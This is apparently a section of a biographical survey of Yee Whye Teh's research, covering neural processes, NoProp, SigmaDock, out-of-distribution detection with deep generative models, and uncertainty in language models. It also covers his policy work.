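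Garnelo and colleagues treated an image as a function from a pixel's position to its brightness. Given a few pixels of a handwritten digit, their model, a neural process, drew several different digits that fitted them, and with more pixels it settled on one. They also used it to find the lowest point of an unknown curve. It needed 26% as many steps as random search, while a Gaussian process with exactly the right kernel needed 14%. In a harder test, a program had to learn by trial which of five actions gave the highest reward. On a scale where random choice scores 100 and lower is better, the neural process scored 22.1 on the hardest setting, against 49.6 for NeuralLinear, one of the strongest earlier methods. Unlike NeuralLinear, the neural process had been trained on similar problems beforehand. MAML, which had the same training, scored 22.9.

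The model's predictions were often wrong even at the points it had been given. Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Neural Processes*, suspected that the averaging step was the cause. With four known points, each contributes a quarter of the summary, even when the model has to predict the value right next to one of them. This makes it hard for the decoder to pick out the relevant point. Longer summary vectors helped only up to a limit.

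Their solution was attention, the mechanism that transformers use to weigh different parts of their input. For each new input x, the network computes a weight for every known point and uses the weighted average

r*(x) = w_1(x) r_1 + … + w_n(x) r_n

in which the weights add up to 1 and the most relevant points get the largest. Equal weights bring back the original model. Kim and colleagues kept the random vector z, drawn from an overall summary as before, so that each sampled curve still hangs together.

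Attention requires more computation. With n known points and m predictions, the work grows as n(n + m) instead of n + m, so 100 known points and 1,000 predictions take on the order of 110,000 operations instead of 1,100. Much of this can run in parallel, however, and the new model learned faster even in wall-clock time. On simulated curves, it reproduced the known points better than the original ever did, in a tenth of the training time.

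Adding attention did not fix a more basic flaw in neural processes. Predicting ten values together can give a different answer from predicting five, treating them as known and then predicting the other five, whereas the two methods would agree in a true distribution over functions. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that the model can still approximate a consistent distribution. Users lose the guarantee of consistency but gain speed and no longer have to choose a kernel. Others have since built many variants. *The Neural Process Family* (2022), a survey, lists versions for graphs and sequences, and *Neural Bridge Processes* (2025) cites newer ones based on transformers.

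### Language models, training methods and molecules

The bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 251 papers by Teh from 1998 to 2025, though it counts some twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. He is one of many authors on some recent papers, including *Griffin* (2024), a DeepMind paper on a language model design. A standard transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Griffin limits this comparison, called attention, to nearby words and carries older information forward in a fixed-size summary. It matched the performance of Meta's Llama 2 after training on less than a sixth as much text.

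In 2025 Teh returned to an old question, whether a network can learn without passing errors back through all its layers. In *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025), each block of the network gets the image and a noisy version of the correct label, and learns to recover the clean label. The blocks can train separately because the user sets the noise level for each one in advance. To classify a new image, the network starts with pure noise in place of the label, and each block in turn removes some of it. Each block has several layers and still uses backpropagation to train them, so the paper's later title includes the phrase "without full back-propagation".

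NoProp was more accurate than earlier methods that avoid backpropagation on three standard sets of small images. These results are far from showing that it could train a large modern model. The deep belief network also learned one layer at a time, but each of its layers found its own features, whereas in NoProp the user fixes what passes between the blocks. Li and colleagues concede that their network arguably does not learn representations at all.

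*GEM* (2025), which Teh co-wrote with a large group, presents a software library for training language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and can use tools. The library provides a standard set of practice tasks and a common way to connect models to them. *GEM* shows that the library does not depend on any one training system by running the same algorithm in five of them. The algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, the noisy estimator that the Concrete distribution was designed to avoid. An agent's tools and tasks are usually not smooth functions, so gradients cannot be passed through them.

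Teh's recent work on molecules includes docking, the task of predicting how a small molecule, such as a possible drug, sits in a pocket of a protein. Many earlier neural networks predicted the molecule's position and the angle of each bond that can rotate. This describes the molecule's placement with few numbers, but turning one bond in the middle moves every atom beyond it, so the effect of each change is hard to learn. *SigmaDock* (Prat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts the molecule at those bonds and treats the pieces as rigid. Its network starts with the pieces scattered at random and learns to move and turn them until they fit together in the pocket. Alvaro Prat led the work, and Teh was one of the supervisors.

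Splitting a molecule into rigid pieces means predicting more numbers. A molecule with five rotatable bonds needs 11 numbers in the older approach (five angles and six for its overall position and orientation), but 36 when split into six rigid pieces. Prat and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring pieces where they could, which removed about a third of the pieces and would reduce the total in this example to 24. They also gave the network information about the bond lengths and angles that should hold between the pieces.

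On a standard test set, SigmaDock's first answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% to 32.8% for other recent deep learning methods. To count as right, an answer had to be within 2 ångströms of the true position on average and chemically plausible, which many earlier networks' answers were not. Prat and colleagues report that theirs is the first deep learning method to beat classical physics-based docking on this benchmark's standard split of training and test data. They also report that it performs as well as AlphaFold 3, which needed far more training data. But SigmaDock is given the location of the pocket and the exact shape the protein takes once the molecule has bound, while AlphaFold 3 has to predict the protein's shape as well. Researchers searching for new drugs may not know that shape in advance.

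Teh continued to publish with Prat in 2026. He also leads Oxford's part of a joint project with Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore on the reliability of language models. An Oxford job notice from early 2026, *Postdoctoral research associate*, offered a post on the project until January 2028.

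## Research on uncertainty in AI models and public statements about AI

A neural network trained to tell dogs from trucks will still give an answer when shown a house number, and it may be very confident. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source than the training data. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed, as a safeguard, training a second model on how the inputs are distributed and rejecting any input to which it gives a low likelihood. By 2018 deep generative models, which are neural networks trained to model the distribution of data such as images, seemed good enough to do this.

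Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that they were not. The other authors were Teh, Dilan Gorur and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. They tested three types of model. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it. A variational autoencoder explains an image through hidden variables, and its likelihood has to be approximated. Glow is a "flow", a reversible network f that turns an image x into a point f(x) with a simple known distribution, usually a normal one. Its likelihood is exact:

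log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|

Here p_z is the simple distribution, and the last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches space around x.

The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from another data set |
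|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between 3.464 and 2.389 is about 3,300 bits per image. The model gave house numbers, which were not in its training data, a far higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder did the same on both pairs. Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood after training on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher likelihood.

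### Why the house numbers won

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term was the cause, because it was clearly higher for house numbers while the other term was slightly lower. They therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

Their explanation is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a model that is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average log density is −1.42 on its own samples but −1.04 on numbers with mean 0 and variance 0.25, because those crowd around the peak. For images, they assumed that two data sets have the same mean x0 and approximated log p by a quadratic around it:

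average log p(new data) − average log p(training data) ≈ ½ Tr[K (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

K holds the second derivatives of log p at x0 (the curvature), the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two data sets, and Tr adds up the diagonal. Where the curvature is negative, as it is at a peak, data with less variance get a higher likelihood. For the constant-volume Glow, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the new data, the right-hand side becomes

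(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of the house-number images in each colour channel. The a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution. Since squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers almost regardless of what the network has learned. That would explain why the gap persisted throughout training and why averaging five separately trained networks did not remove it. The formula also correctly predicts that greying an image, which shrinks its variance, raises its likelihood.

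The authors called the approximation crude. It covers only the constant-volume version of Glow, so it is a plausible explanation rather than a derivation for ordinary Glow and the other two types of model. They urged caution in using deep generative models on unfamiliar inputs or "in unprotected user-facing systems". They did not conclude that the models were defective. They noted that other researchers had detected unfamiliar inputs by using a different score or by including outliers in the training data.

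### The typicality test

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa, Teh and Lakshminarayanan addressed why the CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers even though it assigns them high likelihood. They answered that high probability density is not the same as high probability.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so the distance is close to √3072, or about 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about e^1536 times higher than at 55, but the region around the centre is so small that a sample practically never lands there. The shell between 53 and 58 is an example of a typical set, the set of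 outcomes whose negative log likelihood is close to its average.

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues built on this idea flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs it computes

ε = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average negative log likelihood of the training data. If ε is larger than in 99% of batches drawn from held-out data of the familiar kind, the test flags the batch. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches it caught, with false alarms at 5% or less.

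| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test therefore fixes the best-known failure only for batches, but a deployed system often has to assess one input at a time. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well on the photographs. In the last row, the likelihoods of the two data sets overlap almost perfectly, so no test based only on likelihoods can separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that this limitation seemed worse than the one they had reported the year before.

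### Is the model at fault, or the method?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attributed the failures to flaws in the models. They assumed that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would not produce a house number, even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, and the ordinary likelihood test would work. They acknowledged that this assumption can't be tested.

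A very small error is enough to make a model fail as a detector of unfamiliar images, even if it generates good images. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images, split equally, each of them gets a probability of one in a million, while each familiar image drops to 0.99 in a million. The unfamiliar images now have the higher likelihood, although the average log likelihood of familiar images has fallen only from −13.82 to −13.83.

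Zhang and colleagues also argued that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a long series of tosses of a biased coin with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains series with about 75% heads. It excludes the series of all heads, although that series is more probable than any single series with exactly 75% heads. Replacing one of those series with the all-heads series gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. They also proved that no test of single inputs can do better than chance against every possible alternative, so a researcher has to specify which unfamiliar inputs matter.

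The 2019 test still has some use. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it works by compensating for the models' errors, and they acknowledged that Nalisnick's group had written about the typical set of the model, not of the true data. In practice, the two groups disagree about whether to change the score or the model.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, went further and argued that even a perfect generative model would not be enough to tell whether an input came from an unfamiliar source. That requires comparing the input's probability under the unfamiliar source with its probability under the familiar one, and a generative model supplies only the second. If familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data one with mean 2, the true model wrongly flags very negative numbers as unfamiliar. A model that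 wrongly places the familiar mean far below zero ranks the inputs better.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defended likelihood in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They used a pretrained network to summarise each image's content, then modelled the summaries instead of the pixels. They measured how often the method ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 50%. The average over four data sets was 93.2% with summaries from a network called DINOv2, but only 63.8% with those from another, MAE. A simple nearest-neighbour method scored 93.1% with DINOv2, so much of the accuracy comes from the summaries. The two 2025 papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, as Li and colleagues pointed out, and Ding and colleagues chose coordinates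 in which differences of content count for more.

Researchers still use the typicality test as a baseline. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used a flow to turn a single image back into noise, then checked whether the thousands of values in that noise looked like independent draws from a normal distribution. They reported that this consistently outperformed both plain likelihood and typicality.

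### From network weights to clarifying questions

Teh and 24 co-authors, including his old collaborator Max Welling, made the case for Bayesian deep learning in *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). A Bayesian network has a posterior distribution over many settings of its weights instead of a single setting, and disagreement among those settings signals uncertainty. The paper argued that Bayesian methods are needed more than ever for large models. As an example, the group asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the proper name of a molecule that is in fact sulfuric acid. Bing Chat agreed with 100% confidence and Llama 2 with 90%.

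The example establishes the problem but does not show that Bayesian methods would solve it. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledged that the main obstacle is the amount of computation these methods need. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, converges more slowly than ordinary training. Training several networks and averaging them is a strong alternative, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. They accepted that if uncertainty estimates cost too much, the money might be better spent on making the model more accurate. Among other remedies, they proposed treating only part of a network, such as its last layer, in a Bayesian way.

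A more basic objection came from Li and colleagues, two of whom, Tim Rudner and Andrew Gordon Wilson, had also signed the position paper. With unlimited training data, the posterior over the weights narrows to a point, so uncertainty about the weights vanishes even though some inputs are still unfamiliar. Uncertainty about the weights therefore cannot be the same as unfamiliarity, however well one computes it.

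Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing itself. Teh wrote his next paper on the subject, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien et al., 2025), with colleagues including Desi Ivanova and Wee Sun Lee. It went beyond uncertainty about a model's weights, defining epistemic uncertainty as any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. For a language model, an experiment might be a clarifying question, a different prompt template or a new set of worked examples. Uncertainty that is aleatoric for one system can therefore be epistemic for another that is allowed to question the user.

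The measure is the expected information gain, which dates back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. For a request x, an answer Y and a clarification C, it is

I(Y; C | x) = H[P(Y | x)] − E_C H[P(Y | x, C)]

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as probability spreads over more answers. E_C is the average over possible clarifications. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia and the model gives Atlanta and Tbilisi 50% each, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the model asks "the state or the country?" and would then give one city 90% whichever the user answers, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits and the question removes 0.53 bits. If the model instead splits its probability between two dates for an obscure battle, asking what the user meant doesn't reduce the entropy, and looking the battle up would be the better experiment.

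Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the formula to clarify earlier work. One group had computed the same quantity for ambiguous questions and called it aleatoric because it came from the data, yet proposed reducing it by asking the user. The framework is limited because developers must think of the possible sources of uncertainty in advance, and trying every combination of clarifications, templates and examples quickly becomes infeasible. It also doesn't help with confident errors like the sulfuric acid answer, because when a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, the entropy is already close to zero and there is almost nothing to reduce.

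One of the three objections the paper answers comes from critics of Bayesian methods, who hold that nobody can assign probabilities to possibilities they have not imagined. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replied that a language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, so an unimagined possibility can be treated as a rare event. This reply is weak, because a model can give the right sentence a tiny probability and still fail to recognise the situation. Another objection is that priors are arbitrary. The researchers replied that a language model can itself simulate likely clarifications, but conceded that priors on matters beyond the model's knowledge remain a problem.

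They answered the third objection, that larger models will become reliable anyway, by arguing that language is inherently ambiguous and that some knowledge rarely gets written down.

### Public statements about AI

Teh has also done policy work as a member of the working group behind *Machine learning* (2017), a report by the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, according to the University of Oxford's *Peter Donnelly and Yee Whye Teh co-authors RS machine learning report*. The statistician Peter Donnelly chaired the group. The group called for "careful stewardship" of the technology over the following decade, according to AI Forum New Zealand's *Machine Learning requires ‘Careful Stewardship’ urges Royal Society*. Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* reports that they also asked funding bodies to support research on public confidence in machine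 learning as well as on technical problems. These collective recommendations are weak evidence of Teh's personal views. So is his participation in the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, for which SCAI published a biography that covers his career but not his opinions.

In a short interview on a University of Oxford web page, Teh named "understanding intelligence itself" as the biggest opportunity or challenge in AI. He wondered how researchers could specify, measure and engineer the different abilities that make up intelligence. Despite AI's successes, he said, "we have barely scratched the surface", a remark more about the scientific understanding of intelligence than about what AI systems can do. The page is undated, so he may have said this before the current generation of AI systems.
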